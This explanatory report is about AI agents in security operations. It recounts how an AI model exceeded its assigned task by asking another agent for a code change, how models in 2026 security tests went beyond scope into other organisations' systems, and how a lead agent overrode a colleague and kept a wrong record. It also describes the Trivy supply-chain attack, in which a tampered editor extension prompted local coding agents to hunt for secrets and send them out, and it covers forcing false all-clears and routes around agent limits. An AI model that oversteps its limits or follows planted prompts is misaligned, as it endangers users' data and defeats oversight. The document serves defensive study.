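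Clinton considers a list of permitted outside destinations the strongest control against prompt injection. Even if planted text takes over the agent, the agent cannot send stolen data to an address that is not on the list. This protects confidential data, but it does not stop an attacker with the simpler aim of getting an alert closed, because the agent is always permitted to do nothing and no limit on its tools can prevent that.

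To prevent false all-clears, Pandey and Bhujang recommend that the model cite the fields that support a harmless verdict, and that it recommend inaction only when a program can check the reason. A SOC could go further and have that program reject any all-clear that relies on a field an outsider can write. For example, the program would not accept a note in a browser name that the security team has approved a scan, but it would accept a matching entry in the company's own change records. The agent would escalate more harmless alerts, because many have no such entry, and an intruder who could write to the change records could still deceive it.

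## What happens when the security tool itself is compromised?

An attacker who takes over a security tool can use its access to steal from the organisation it protects, while the tool goes on producing normal reports. This happened in March 2026 to Trivy, a free vulnerability scanner that many companies run whenever they build software. The attackers stole passwords and used them to reach other projects within days. A few weeks earlier, someone had also altered Trivy's add-on for a code editor so that it told AI agents on developers' machines to search for secrets.

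### Why attackers want a monitoring tool

A monitoring tool has to read data from many systems, so its account often has more access than most employees do. It needs passwords or access tokens for the systems it checks, and the machine it runs on may hold others. Companies usually run the Trivy scanner in a build pipeline, the automated process that tests and publishes their software. That pipeline often holds the keys to their cloud accounts, and malicious code inside the scanner can steal those keys even if the scanner never uses them.

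The tool runs on a schedule, usually with nobody watching, and people take a report with no findings as good news. If an attacker makes the tool overlook something, the report looks the same as it would if there were nothing to find.

### The February break-in

Aqua Security, a cloud-security company, owns Trivy, but the tool's code is public on GitHub and anyone can propose a change. In February, one of the project's automated checks ran code from such proposals with access to the project's secrets. According to *MegaGame10418*, by the security company BoostSecurity, an account of that name opened a proposal at 00:18 UTC on 27 February and closed it a minute later. By 00:28 the attacker had probably received an access token for aqua-bot, a service account Aqua used for automated work. BoostSecurity says its scanner had detected the weakness three months earlier, but does not mention telling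 Aqua.

The token gave access to far more than one project. Proulx (2026) found in *20 Days Later* that at least 33 automated jobs across Aqua's repositories used it.

Many reports blamed a different account, hackerbot-claw, which described itself as an "autonomous security research agent powered by claude-opus-4-5". StepSecurity, another security company, reports that this account searched public repositories for similar weaknesses between 21 February and 2 March. StepSecurity also held it responsible for stealing Trivy's token. ramimac (2026), in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*, calls that claim false and cites Aqua's own post-mortem, which found that hackerbot-claw behaved differently from the other intruder. (ramimac is Rami McCarthy, a researcher at the security company Wiz.)

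The timing supports ramimac. According to the audit-log timeline that the blogger Robert reproduces, someone began using the stolen token at 12:01 on 27 February, 15 hours before hackerbot-claw made its proposal to Trivy. One person could still have run both accounts, as a Trivy maintainer suspected at the time. Proulx also notes that aqua-bot created branches named with the same two emoji hackerbot-claw used. The claim that an AI agent broke into Trivy is therefore unproven, and the other account probably stole the token.

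### A prompt aimed at developers' AI agents

The February intruder also reached Trivy's extension for VS Code, a popular code editor. NVD's *CVE-2026-28353 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, covers version 1.8.12, which was available on the OpenVSX marketplace and contained code designed to make a local AI coding agent collect sensitive information and send it out. OSV's *Malicious code in aquasecurityofficial.trivy-vulnerability-scanner* (2026), which includes a report from Google's open-source security team, also lists version 1.8.13. According to a summary of van der Zee and Burckhardt's *Unauthorized AI Agent Execution Code Published to OpenVSX*, the added code was absent from the extension's public repository, so anyone who reviewed only the repository would have missed it.

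The extension tried to start five coding assistants: Claude, Codex, Gemini, GitHub Copilot and Kiro. According to Heal Security, the extension ran them in the background, with settings that skip the user's approval, while its normal features kept working. In version 1.8.12, the attacker used a prompt of about 2,000 words to instruct the agent to act as a forensic investigator, look for passwords, financial records and private messages, and send what it found through any available channel, including email. Both versions relied on the agent to search, so the attacker did not have to write a program for each kind of file.

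An agent that reads instructions planted in a log can in principle recognise that they come from someone other than the user, but here the prompt arrived as if the user had typed it. It would not have passed through filters on incoming data, and a virus scanner that looks for known malicious programs may not flag English text.

The public advisories show what the code was designed to do, but not whether any agent obeyed it or anyone lost data. Robert puts the exposure at about 34 hours and reports no public repository of stolen data. That is only partly reassuring, because version 1.8.12 also included instructions for agents to use private channels. Some models may have refused the request, as OpenClaw's assistant refused the instructions in its logs.

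### The release of 19 March

Aqua disclosed the February break-in on 1 March. It replaced its credentials over a few days, according to the maintainers' advisory, GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026). The advisory raises the possibility that the attacker used a token that still worked to copy the new credentials as Aqua created them. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) is firmer and attributes the attacker's return to credentials that were still valid.

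On 19 March the attacker used the aqua-bot account to publish a malicious version of the scanner, 0.69.4. The attacker also altered trivy-action and setup-trivy, two ready-made steps that companies use to add Trivy to their pipelines. Most projects identify the version they want by a tag, a label such as 0.34.2 that points to one saved state of the code. Anyone with enough access to the repository can move a tag to point to different code. The attacker moved 76 of the 77 tags on trivy-action and all seven on setup-trivy, so pipelines that had used the same version for years ran new code even though the companies had changed nothing. Early outside reports counted 75 of 76 tags on trivy-action.

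The advisory gives these exposure times, in UTC:

| Component | Available from | Until | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner, version 0.69.4 | 19 March, 18:22 | 19 March, about 21:42 | about 3 hours |
| trivy-action | 19 March, about 17:43 | 20 March, about 05:40 | about 12 hours |
| setup-trivy | 19 March, about 17:43 | 19 March, about 21:44 | about 4 hours |
| Docker Hub images 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 | 22 March, 15:43 | 23 March, about 01:40 | about 10 hours |

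Aqua Security says its team had identified and contained the attack by about 20:38 on 19 March, but the altered trivy-action tags remained in place for another nine hours. The last row of the table shows a second wave, in which the attacker used separate credentials for Docker Hub, a registry of ready-to-run software, to publish two more malicious versions. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warns anyone who downloaded an affected image, including the one labelled "latest", between the evening of 19 March and the early hours of 23 March.

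The altered pipeline steps ran the malicious code before the real scan, so users still saw the scan results they expected. The malicious code searched the machine's memory and more than 50 file locations for secrets, encrypted what it found, and sent it to a web address that resembled Aqua's but had two letters swapped. On developers' own machines, version 0.69.4 also installed a program that regularly checked for further code to run.

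The attacker also interfered with the response. Proulx reports that aqua-bot deleted the public discussion where people were sharing information about the February break-in, and that dozens of automated accounts then flooded the discussion that replaced it with praise.

### How far the damage spread

One victim was LiteLLM, a library that programs use to send requests to AI models. Its developers ran the malicious Trivy in their build pipeline, and the attackers stole the token for publishing new versions. They released two backdoored versions on 24 March, according to Flare's *Unmasking TeamPCP, King of Software Supply Chain Attacks*. The library usually gets about 95 million downloads a month, according to Flare, but that figure doesn't show how many people installed the backdoored versions. *Trivy Supply Chain Compromise*, by the security vendor SafeDep, reports that the attackers also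 used stolen tokens to publish, within 60 seconds, malicious versions of more than 64 packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript.

Only part of Trivy's large user base ran the bad code. Proulx says more than 10,000 automated workflows on GitHub refer to trivy-action. StepSecurity examined 767 public repositories and confirmed malicious runs in 45 of them, about 6%. In five of those, the run exposed the project's secrets, such as cloud or registry passwords. The figures don't include private repositories, where companies keep most of their internal code.

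ramimac summarises two investigations of what followed. Wiz found that the attackers tested stolen keys to see which still worked, and within 24 hours began listing a victim's users, servers and databases. Kudelski Security examined a case in which they scanned 24 cloud storage areas. The victim had not been recording who read its files, so it had no direct record of what they had taken. ramimac also lists many later victims of the same group, TeamPCP, including about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories, but they do not all necessarily trace back to Trivy. Two alleged members were under arrest by the end of August.

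Aqua found no sign that the attack had reached its commercial products. It builds them on separate systems with separate credentials, and adopts new versions of Trivy only after a delay and a security review.

### What changes when the tool is an agent

Trivy could expose any secrets on the machine where it ran. An investigation agent may also have legitimate access to chat messages, internal documents and the SIEM, as Anthropic's CLUE does. An attacker who controls such an agent can ask it where the valuable data is. Misuse is also harder to spot, because a sudden search of company chat would be clearly abnormal for a scanner but may be routine for an investigation agent.

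A company that ran the malicious Trivy could recover by installing a clean version and replacing its credentials, although it also had to check developers' machines for the added program. Recovery is harder if an agent keeps notes between runs, because reinstalling the agent may not erase them. GitHub's red team agent filed no ticket for a weak installer because its saved notes already listed the problem. If an attacker added a false note like that, the agent might keep ignoring a real flaw after the company had removed the intruder. The company would have to clear the notes or restore a copy from before the break-in.

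Attackers can also get in through skills, such as the instructions that REFINE writes for its agent, and through connectors, which are programs that link the agent to other services, such as a ticket system. Companies can get both from outside suppliers. A malicious skill may contain no code, since one sentence can be enough to make an agent treat certain alerts as harmless. A connector often holds a token for the service it links to. If the connector runs on the supplier's server, the supplier can change it without the customer installing anything, much as the moved tags changed Trivy.

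LiteLLM shows that this risk is real, because software like it can sit between an agent and its model. Because LiteLLM's developers used Trivy, a company that never used it could still have installed a backdoored component in its own agent.

Attackers have also targeted agents in build pipelines directly. Orca Security reports that hackerbot-claw's attempts in February included a prompt injection against another project's Claude-based workflow. The project detected and blocked it.

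### Keeping lasting credentials away from the agent

If the February check had not had access to a powerful token, the attacker could not have stolen one. GitHub's agent workflows limit this risk by keeping tokens out of the agent's container.

Where a job does need a credential, it can use one that expires quickly. The February thief probably had the token by 00:28 but first used it at 12:01, so a token valid for an hour would have expired by then. A faster thief could still have done damage within the hour. Short-lived credentials would also have reduced the danger in March, when Aqua failed to replace all of its credentials, because any it overlooked would have expired on their own. Aqua says it is moving away from long-lived tokens.

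The job that publishes software always needs permission to publish, so it should do nothing else. According to Proulx, the step that fetched the source code in Trivy's release process also had access to the passwords for three registries and the key Aqua used to sign some of its packages.

### An allowlist for outbound traffic

Field Effect, a security vendor, recommends restricting outbound traffic from build and scanning systems. An allowlist of destinations would have blocked the first attempt to send out the stolen secrets in March, because the look-alike address would not have been on it.

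If the first transfer failed, however, the malware tried to create a public repository in the victim's GitHub account and upload the secrets there. Most pipelines on GitHub have to reach GitHub, so a simple allowlist of sites would have let this through. Aqua Security notes that this fallback needed a token with a user's wider rights and would have failed with the default token that GitHub gives each job. The allowlist and the limited token therefore work best together.

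The altered editor extension is harder to contain this way because it ran on developers' machines, where people need email, GitHub and much of the web. A company could run coding agents in a separate environment with its own short list of allowed destinations, but an extension that starts an agent outside that environment would bypass the restriction.

### Pinned versions

Pinning means naming the exact code to run by its hash, a fingerprint calculated from the contents. The attacker moved the tags to different code, which can't be done with a hash, so companies that had pinned both Trivy steps to safe versions kept running the original code.

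Pinning has to cover everything the pinned code fetches. Companies that had pinned trivy-action to a version from before 9 April 2025 could still get the malicious setup-trivy, because those versions looked it up by tag. Pinned code can also be malicious from the start. The attacker's change to Trivy's release process pinned a common build step to a forged version, and Proulx says the pinning looked like good security practice.

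GitHub also lets projects lock a release against later changes. According to the GitHub advisory, this feature protected the one trivy-action tag that the attacker did not move. Aqua, citing analysis by the security company Socket, says instead that the attacker left the tag alone because that version was the base for the forgeries and there was little to gain by replacing it. Aqua also warns that GitHub showed an "Immutable" badge beside the poisoned tags, possibly because the attacker had locked them after the change.

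Delaying updates also helps. Version 0.69.4 was available for about three hours, so a company that waits a week to install routine updates would never have installed it. But Cloudflare says some security teams aim to install fixes within two hours, which conflicts with waiting. A company can quickly install fixes for flaws that attackers could use against it and delay other updates.

After the attack, the Apache Software Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, stopped allowing build steps just because GitHub had verified their creators. Its *Trivy Security Incident* describes how the foundation disabled all the steps it had allowed on that basis and required projects to request approval for the ones they needed. The foundation accepted that some builds might fail in the meantime.

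The same precautions apply to an agent's skills and connectors. A company can store its own copy of a skill and check its hash before each run, but someone still has to read the text before approving it. If a connector runs on a supplier's server, the company can pin only the part it installs.

### A second monitor with its own accounts

A second monitor could have shortened the theft, though it would not have prevented it. Such a monitor has to watch what the first tool does as well as what it reports. Testing the scanner with a planted flaw would have raised no suspicion on 19 March because the real scan ran as usual. A network monitor could have detected the pipeline contacting an unfamiliar address. Proulx, who writes for BoostSecurity, says the company's own system flagged aqua-bot's unusual deletions and releases as they happened.

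The second monitor should not share a service account with the first, or keep its records where the first monitor's account can delete them. Aqua-bot's token was enough to remove a public discussion of the break-in, and Wiz found that the attackers deleted the logs of jobs they had run in victims' accounts. If two agents share a connector or a store of notes, tampering with it can mislead both.

The monitor also needs the right records. Proulx notes that moving an existing tag leaves no entry in the public archive of GitHub events, so a monitor that relied on that archive would have missed the change to trivy-action. To detect the change, it would have had to save the hash behind each tag and check regularly whether the hash had changed.

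## What should the agent be allowed to do without approval?

An agent can reasonably act without approval when its mistakes would do little harm and someone could quickly undo them. Opening a ticket meets that test, and changing production code usually doesn't. Many steps to contain an attack fall between the two, and whether they need approval depends on the target. A company also has to consider future models when it sets permissions, because a more capable model may use the same tools in ways nobody planned.

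### Anthropic's incident-response agent

Clinton describes an agent that Anthropic built to do much of the paperwork when a security incident wakes an engineer at night. Its three tools let it read production logs, open a Slack channel and run the incident process there, and draft a review of the incident afterwards.

Anthropic's security team asks four questions about every proposed agent. Clinton gives these answers for this one:

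| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What untrusted content does it read? | None, because the logs and chat are internal |
| What actions can it take, and on whose behalf? | It reads widely but writes only new documents and Slack messages, under a service account |
| What is its blast radius? | Some mildly sensitive log lines posted in a restricted chat channel |
| What can the company observe? | Every action, because all of them are recorded in the SIEM |

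The first answer is doubtful if the logs contain any text from outsiders. The third turned out to be too narrow.

In November 2025 Anthropic moved the agent from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 without changing its tools, permissions or instructions. During a later incident, the agent found the cause of the fault in an error record before the engineer arrived. In its recorded reasoning, the agent noted that it had finished its assigned work and considered fixing the problem. It had no access to the code, but another agent on Slack did, so it asked that agent to write a fix. The second agent submitted the change, and a person reviewed it before it went into production.

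Clinton thinks the controls worked. The exchange took place in a Slack channel, which Clinton counts as having a human on the loop, and a person still had to review the code. Clinton estimates that the worst outcome would have been a proposed code change containing a line from a production log. Anthropic has since made such requests between agents a regular part of its incident response.

The code review held, but the claim that humans supervised the agent is weaker. The agent acted because no human was there, and the team pieced together its reasoning from the logs afterwards. People can step in only if someone is reading the channel at the time. Clinton's worst case also seems too mild, since a tired reviewer could have approved a faulty fix in the middle of the night.

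### How a chat permission became a way to change code

Permission to post in Slack can be riskier when the agent makes requests than when it only posts updates, because the effect of a request depends on what the recipients can do. The incident-response agent had no access to code, but it got a code change written by asking for one in Slack.

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that run IT systems, grades autonomy by the strongest action a system takes without a new human decision. By that measure, the agent's autonomy rose in November 2025, although nobody gave it new permissions. According to the survey, an investigating agent with read-only access does not gain the power to change anything by getting better at choosing its searches, but this is true only if it can't ask anyone else to make the change.

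Clinton concludes that companies should limit an agent's access and actions rather than rely on what they believe the current model cannot do. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) also distinguishes what an agent can do from what its organisation allows. Clinton recommends planning for the model that will exist in six months, and warns against using long, careful prompts as controls because later versions of an application tend to drop them.

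If a company fears that an agent will delete its production database, Clinton advises removing the delete command from the agent's tools. The Slack episode shows that this may not be enough, because another agent may still have that command. A coding agent could also delete the database through an engineer's browser or command line, according to Clinton. Before upgrading a model, a company should therefore list the people and other agents that receive the agent's messages, and what each could do on request.

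### Ranking actions by how easily someone can undo them

A person's approval does not make an action easier to undo. Deleting a backup, for example, is just as permanent if a manager has agreed to it. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action itself, which depends on how the tool works and what a rollback requires in practice.

Australia's cyber agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance recommends classifying actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. Those criteria suggest the following order for five common defensive actions. The limits in the last column are a reasonable starting point, but they don't come from the agencies.

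| Action | How to undo it | What a mistake can cost | Suggested limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a ticket | Close it | A few minutes of someone's time | The agent acts alone |
| Blocking an outside address | Remove the block | A customer or supplier loses access | The agent acts alone, but the block expires and some addresses are exempt |
| Disabling an account | Enable it again | One person can't work, or an administrator can't respond to an attack | The agent acts alone on ordinary accounts and needs approval for administrators |
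| Isolating a server | Reconnect it | Every service that depends on the server stops | A person approves, except for servers agreed in advance |
| Changing production code | Restore the previous version | A fault reaches every user and may damage data | A person approves after tests |

Which action does more harm can depend on the target. Isolating a spare test server does less harm than blocking the address of the company that processes an organization's card payments. Restoring old code doesn't repair data that the faulty version has already damaged. A bad change can also reach many machines at once, as a CrowdStrike update did in 2024.

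Microsoft draws a similar line in its Defender security product, which can contain attacks automatically. It says that a company's security team can undo every automatic action, and that companies can exempt particular accounts, devices and addresses. According to Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action*, the team can re-enable a disabled account or release a contained device from the same screen. A newer feature, still in preview, fully isolates a device from the network. trackr.live's *Defender’s Auto-Isolate Preview* quotes Microsoft's documentation as saying that this feature covers only employees' workstations, although a milder form of containment still applies to servers. The blog also warns that a user whose machine is wrongly isolated may be unable to reach anyone for 90 minutes, so a company needs a plan for releasing machines before it turns the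 feature on.

Closing an alert is harder to classify. Anyone can reopen it with a click, but an action is reversible in practice only if someone notices that it was wrong, and wrongly closed alerts often go unnoticed.

Some actions, such as wiping data or destroying a credential, should either be off limits to the agent or always need approval. The Australian guidance says a person should also review any request to delete logs before it is carried out. An intruder would want those logs deleted, and investigators would need them to find out what the agent had done.

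The guidance also says that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. One reason, given in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), is that an agent told to ask before taking consequential actions may not reliably recognise them. In the Slack episode, a rule that the agent should ask before changing production might not have applied, because the agent only sent a message.

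### When waiting costs more than a mistake

Whether to wait depends on the chance that the attack is real and on the cost of each kind of error. Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real, *C* the cost of acting when it isn't, and *L* the extra damage a real attack does while the agent waits for a person. If the attack is real, the person would approve the same action anyway, so the cost of the action itself is the same either way. Acting at once is cheaper on average if

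*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, which means *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

Suppose an intruder gets into an accountant's laptop at 2:00 on a Saturday morning. By 2:05 the agent has found a program copying the saved passwords and could isolate the laptop immediately. The analyst on call would need until 2:45 to wake up, log in and read the evidence.

The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reports that criminals' average breakout time, the time between first gaining access and moving to another system, was 29 minutes in 2025. At that speed, the intruder reaches a second machine at 2:29, after the agent could have acted but before the analyst would. The fastest breakout CrowdStrike saw took 27 seconds, which would have been too quick for the agent as well.

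If wrongly isolating the laptop costs $200 in lost work, and a 40-minute delay adds $100,000 to the expected damage of a real attack, the agent should act whenever the attack is more than about 0.2% likely. These amounts are invented, but the threshold stays low even if they are wrong by a factor of ten. A company would probably set a higher threshold, because if the agent acted on alerts with a 1% chance of being real, it would isolate 99 healthy laptops for every compromised one, and staff would soon demand to have it turned off.

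The same calculation gives the opposite result for a company's only DNS server, which looks up the network addresses of websites and internal services. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), which describes a design for a security agent, gives mistakenly quarantining such a server as an example of an action the agent must avoid. If the server is sending an unusual number of lookups, an intruder may be using them to smuggle out data, or they may come from new software the company installed that morning.

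Isolating the DNS server would stop most of the company's systems from finding each other. If a two-hour outage costs $100,000 and a 15-minute wait for an engineer would let a real intruder do another $20,000 of damage, the agent should act without approval only if the probability of a real intrusion is above 83%. The engineer might also be unable to log in and undo the isolation without the DNS server. A narrower action, such as blocking the one outside domain that receives the lookups, could stop the leak with far less risk.

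SENTINEL-RL's agent may take only reversible actions on its own, and must attach a script for undoing each one. Isolating the DNS server would qualify because someone can reconnect it, so the design also tries each containment action on a simulated copy of the network to look for knock-on failures. This check can miss a failure if the copy leaves out a dependency that nobody recorded.

### The argument for machine speed

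In *Autonomous AI Defense*, Aubley (2026) calls for taking AI "off the leash" so that defenders can detect and repair threats at machine speed. Aubley runs Sevii, which sells autonomous defence. He bases his argument on the gap between how fast intruders move and how fast people respond. Figures such as CrowdStrike's support the argument, although CrowdStrike also sells automated defences.

Attacks also tend to come when fewer analysts are at work. Sims reports that the security company Sophos found that attackers launch 88% of ransomware and 79% of data thefts outside business hours. The cases come from 661 investigations in 70 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware activity peaks outside business hours* (2026). A 40-hour working week leaves 76% of all hours outside business hours, so data thieves may have no preference for nights and weekends. But a company that requires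 approval still needs someone available to give it at those times.

Sophos's investigations also found that intruders took 3.4 hours to reach the server running Active Directory, the system that controls accounts on many company networks. A staffed night shift could often respond within that time. The need for speed is therefore a stronger reason to let the agent take the first small step without approval, such as isolating a laptop, than to let it take steps that can wait until an analyst has read the case.

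Aaron Bugal, a field CISO at Sophos, makes this narrower argument in an interview with PCQuest. Bugal would let an agent begin some protective actions before the investigation is complete, such as stopping a suspicious process from spreading or preventing a user from opening new sessions. These may temporarily disrupt legitimate work, but some organisations would prefer that to letting a possible attack continue. Bugal wants a person to be able to review or interrupt actions that could affect essential systems. Sophos also has a product to sell, and its figure of over 50% of cases closed autonomously does not show how many were closed correctly.

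An article from AFCEA, a military communications association, extends the argument to code. It proposes that a commander should be able to authorise patches to go live immediately during a threat, if the system has proved mathematically that the patch fixes the flaw without breaking anything. Such a proof would justify moving some code changes up the ranking, but it covers only the properties someone thought to specify. The article says such methods cut repair times from months to days, so a prompt human review would add little delay.

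### The argument for approval

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies, by contrast, want a person to approve any high-impact action in advance, because one wrong decision could delete important data or bring down a system. They advise organisations to assume agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency. They also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, this advice would exclude most SOC agents, since security logs are usually sensitive.

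The Australian Signals Directorate is less strict in *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026), published the same month. It accepts that AI can run several response playbooks at machine speed during simultaneous attacks, while people decide the high-impact steps. It says autonomous actions should be narrow, approved in advance and reversible. This is close to Bugal's position on small containment steps. The disagreement with Aubley is about large actions during a fast attack, when nobody has time to ask for approval.

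Evidence from simulations favours caution. The four models Barnes tested correctly identified the real threat whenever they acted, but they often wrongly contained other machines and accounts as well. They had fetched trusted evidence about the target before only 38% to 54% of their containment actions. GPT-5.2 acted earliest, at about the fourth of 15 steps, and made the most mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually waited until the tenth or eleventh step and made the fewest, but took no containment action in 37.5% of incidents. Barnes did not test human analysts on the same incidents, and they might also have made many of these mistakes under time pressure.

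These results suggest that the agent should be allowed to isolate a machine without approval only after an ordinary program confirms that it has looked up trusted evidence about that machine. This takes seconds, so it keeps most of the speed that makes autonomy useful.

The Information Security Forum's *Why We Can't Let AI Take the Wheel of Cyber Defense* warns that errors can accumulate in a fully autonomous system because it bases each new decision on its own earlier output. For example, an agent that wrongly decides an account is compromised might isolate every machine the account has used, then treat those machines as evidence of a wider attack.

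An attacker could also cause such a chain on purpose. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reports a SANS Institute warning that, under certain conditions, an attacker could use Microsoft's automatic response to disable all of a company's user accounts. Only someone who still has a working account can undo those actions. A company should therefore cap how many accounts or machines an agent can disable in an hour without approval, and exempt a few emergency administrator accounts from automatic disabling.

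The agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. A second agent helps only if its objection can stop the action. In one simulated incident in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), the lead agent isolated the wrong network gateway. An analyst agent identified the right one and objected, but the lead told it to note the disagreement in its own report, and the final record still listed the wrong gateway as isolated. It would be safer to refer any disagreement to a person.

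*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a workable compromise in which people agree in advance on a set of reversible actions with limited consequences that the agent can take without approval. A person can stop the agent at any moment and checks a sample of its actions afterwards. This lets people decide calmly beforehand rather than in the middle of the night, but they have to imagine the cases that will come up.

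### When models ignore the limits

In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic went beyond their authorised scope during security tests and gained access to other organisations' systems. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) and eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026), the companies had turned off some safeguards for these tests. The results therefore do not show how often this would happen in normal use.

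The Anthropic incidents matter for a security agent because it may have the same skills, along with network access and a goal that a forbidden action could help it reach. The agent could exceed its task even if nobody attacks or deceives it. Anthropic attributes its incidents partly to the models' willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The incident-response agent also went beyond its assigned work, though it used only the access it had and its fix went through review.

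A written instruction to stay within scope is therefore a weak control for actions that could do serious damage. Account permissions and network rules have to block those actions even if the agent tries them, and keeping long-lived credentials from the agent removes another way around the limits. These barriers can also fail. Anthropic found configuration errors in several of its own test environments, and it now runs a separate detector during tests that watches for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. If the detector finds either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A SOC could run a similar detector on its own agent, using an account that the agent can't change.

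## How can people check the agent's decisions?

A SOC probably learns more by checking some of the agent's decisions thoroughly than by having an analyst approve all of them. People look less closely at a tool that is nearly always right, and they are bad at spotting rare errors. Random samples, planted attacks and a second agent can each reveal attacks that the agent dismissed, but someone who can investigate alerts still has to confirm the result.

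### Why approving every verdict is weak oversight

An analyst who approves 400 closed alerts in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each one. If one in 1,000 of those alerts hides an attack, a wrong verdict comes up about once every two and a half days.

People who work in SOCs expect reviews to lapse in these conditions. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations. Almost all rated over-reliance highest among five risks of using language models. One SOC manager predicted that analysts would skip a review because the model had been right before, "and then they skip it again and again". A few interviewees admitted they do not always check a model's output.

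*A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes a similar change among analysts who used an assistant called CyberAlly. At first they verified everything it suggested, but later they intervened only when they thought it necessary. The paper presents this as earned trust. That may be right, but analysts who have stopped checking for errors are also less likely to find them.

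In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) found that some participants in a simulated SOC decided faster and disagreed less as the session went on. Others encountered an early error and kept distrusting the tool even after it improved. Participants also accepted confident wording more readily than cautious wording. Not all of them were SOC analysts. According to the paper, everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, so it is unclear why only some encountered an early error.

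People find rare errors harder to catch, even when no machine is advising them. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. When 10% of the images showed cancer, the students missed 51.1% of those images on average, although they knew how common cancer was in the set. Kaspersky, a security company, describes a similar result for email, in which 33 students found malicious attachments harder to spot the rarer they were. Both experiments tested students, but if the same holds in a SOC, reviewers will find an agent's remaining errors harder to catch as the agent becomes more accurate.

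The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra work. Analysts who review an agent's decisions may do the same, because approving a closed alert takes one click, while reopening it means starting an investigation.

Some evidence suggests that professionals are less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Evidence of the bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy followed wrong AI advice on an easy identification task an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the general public. But in the Microsoft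 trial, a wrong all-clear still raised professional analysts' miss rate by 29 percentage points.

Reviewers can make their own decision before they see the agent's verdict. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), earlier research found that this reduces over-reliance. It also takes nearly as long as investigating from scratch, so a SOC can do this only for a sample of cases.

### Four ways to check closed alerts

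| Check | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random review | Any kind of missed attack, including kinds nobody expected | Most rare errors, unless the sample is very large |
| Planted attacks | A failure to catch known kinds of attack | Kinds of attack that nobody thought to plant |
| A second agent | Errors peculiar to one model or one poor search | Errors that both agents make |
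| Review weighted by cost | Missed attacks on the most important systems | Attacks that start somewhere that seemed unimportant |

**Random review.** Analysts can check a random sample of the alerts the agent closed. If a share *r* of closed alerts are missed attacks, a sample of *n* has a 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ chance of containing at least one. When *r* is one in 1,000, a sample of 100 has about a 10% chance. A 95% chance requires about 3,000 alerts, which take 500 hours to check at ten minutes each. If analysts recognise only half of the attacks they see, they have to check about 6,000 alerts for a 95% chance of finding one.

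When attacks are rare, even a random sample of 3,000 closed alerts with no attacks in it is weak evidence about the agent's miss rate, the share of attack alerts that it closes. In the SOC with 10,000 alerts a day, ten of them from attacks, an agent that closed every alert would miss every attack, but only one in every 1,000 closed alerts would be from an attack. A sample of 3,000 would still contain none of them 5% of the time. Random review does let people look for missed attacks without guessing beforehand what they look like.

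**Staged attacks.** A SOC can measure the miss rate more directly by staging harmless versions of real attacks and counting how many the agent escalates. If the agent catches all 50 of 50 staged attacks, the SOC can conclude with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below about 6%, because an agent with a true miss rate of 5.8% would still have a 5% chance of catching them all. Lowering that limit to 1% would require the agent to catch about 300 in a row.

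These limits apply only to attacks like the planted ones. Web scans made up nearly all of the attack alerts in ALERT-BENCH, but testing an agent on fifty variations of a web scan would show almost nothing about how it handles a stolen administrator account. A SOC can draw its tests from past incidents and its red team, and change them often, but they will still leave out methods that nobody on the team has thought of. The team should also keep its test plans where the agent can't read them, because an agent that searches company chat, as CLUE does, could find the message announcing the test.

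Planted cases can also test the reviewers and keep them alert. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 users of DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete to label medical images. A third of the images had known answers, and the app showed users the right answer after each one. Of the remaining images, 20% showed cancerous cells. When 20% of the known-answer images also showed cancerous cells, users missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells. When half did, users missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

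A SOC could copy this by adding known attacks, wrongly marked as safe, to the review queue and telling reviewers the right answer immediately after they judge each one. It could also use the results to measure what proportion of attacks reviewers recognise, which determines how large a random sample has to be. The effect might be larger or smaller for analysts reading logs.

A second agent can check the first one's decisions. If each misses 10% of attacks for unrelated reasons, only 1% get past both, but if they miss the same attacks, 10% still do. In the test by Tsegai and colleagues, AIDA's separate judge removed false alarms but caught no missed attacks.

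A majority vote does not correct errors that most of the voters share. When 10% of the images showed cancer, the majority verdict of seven students missed more cancers than a single student did, because each student was wrong about cancerous cells more often than right. To catch attacks that one agent misses, a SOC should escalate an alert when either agent recommends it, and accept the extra false alarms. The second agent should use a different model, run its own searches and not see the first one's verdict, though a forged log entry could still mislead both.

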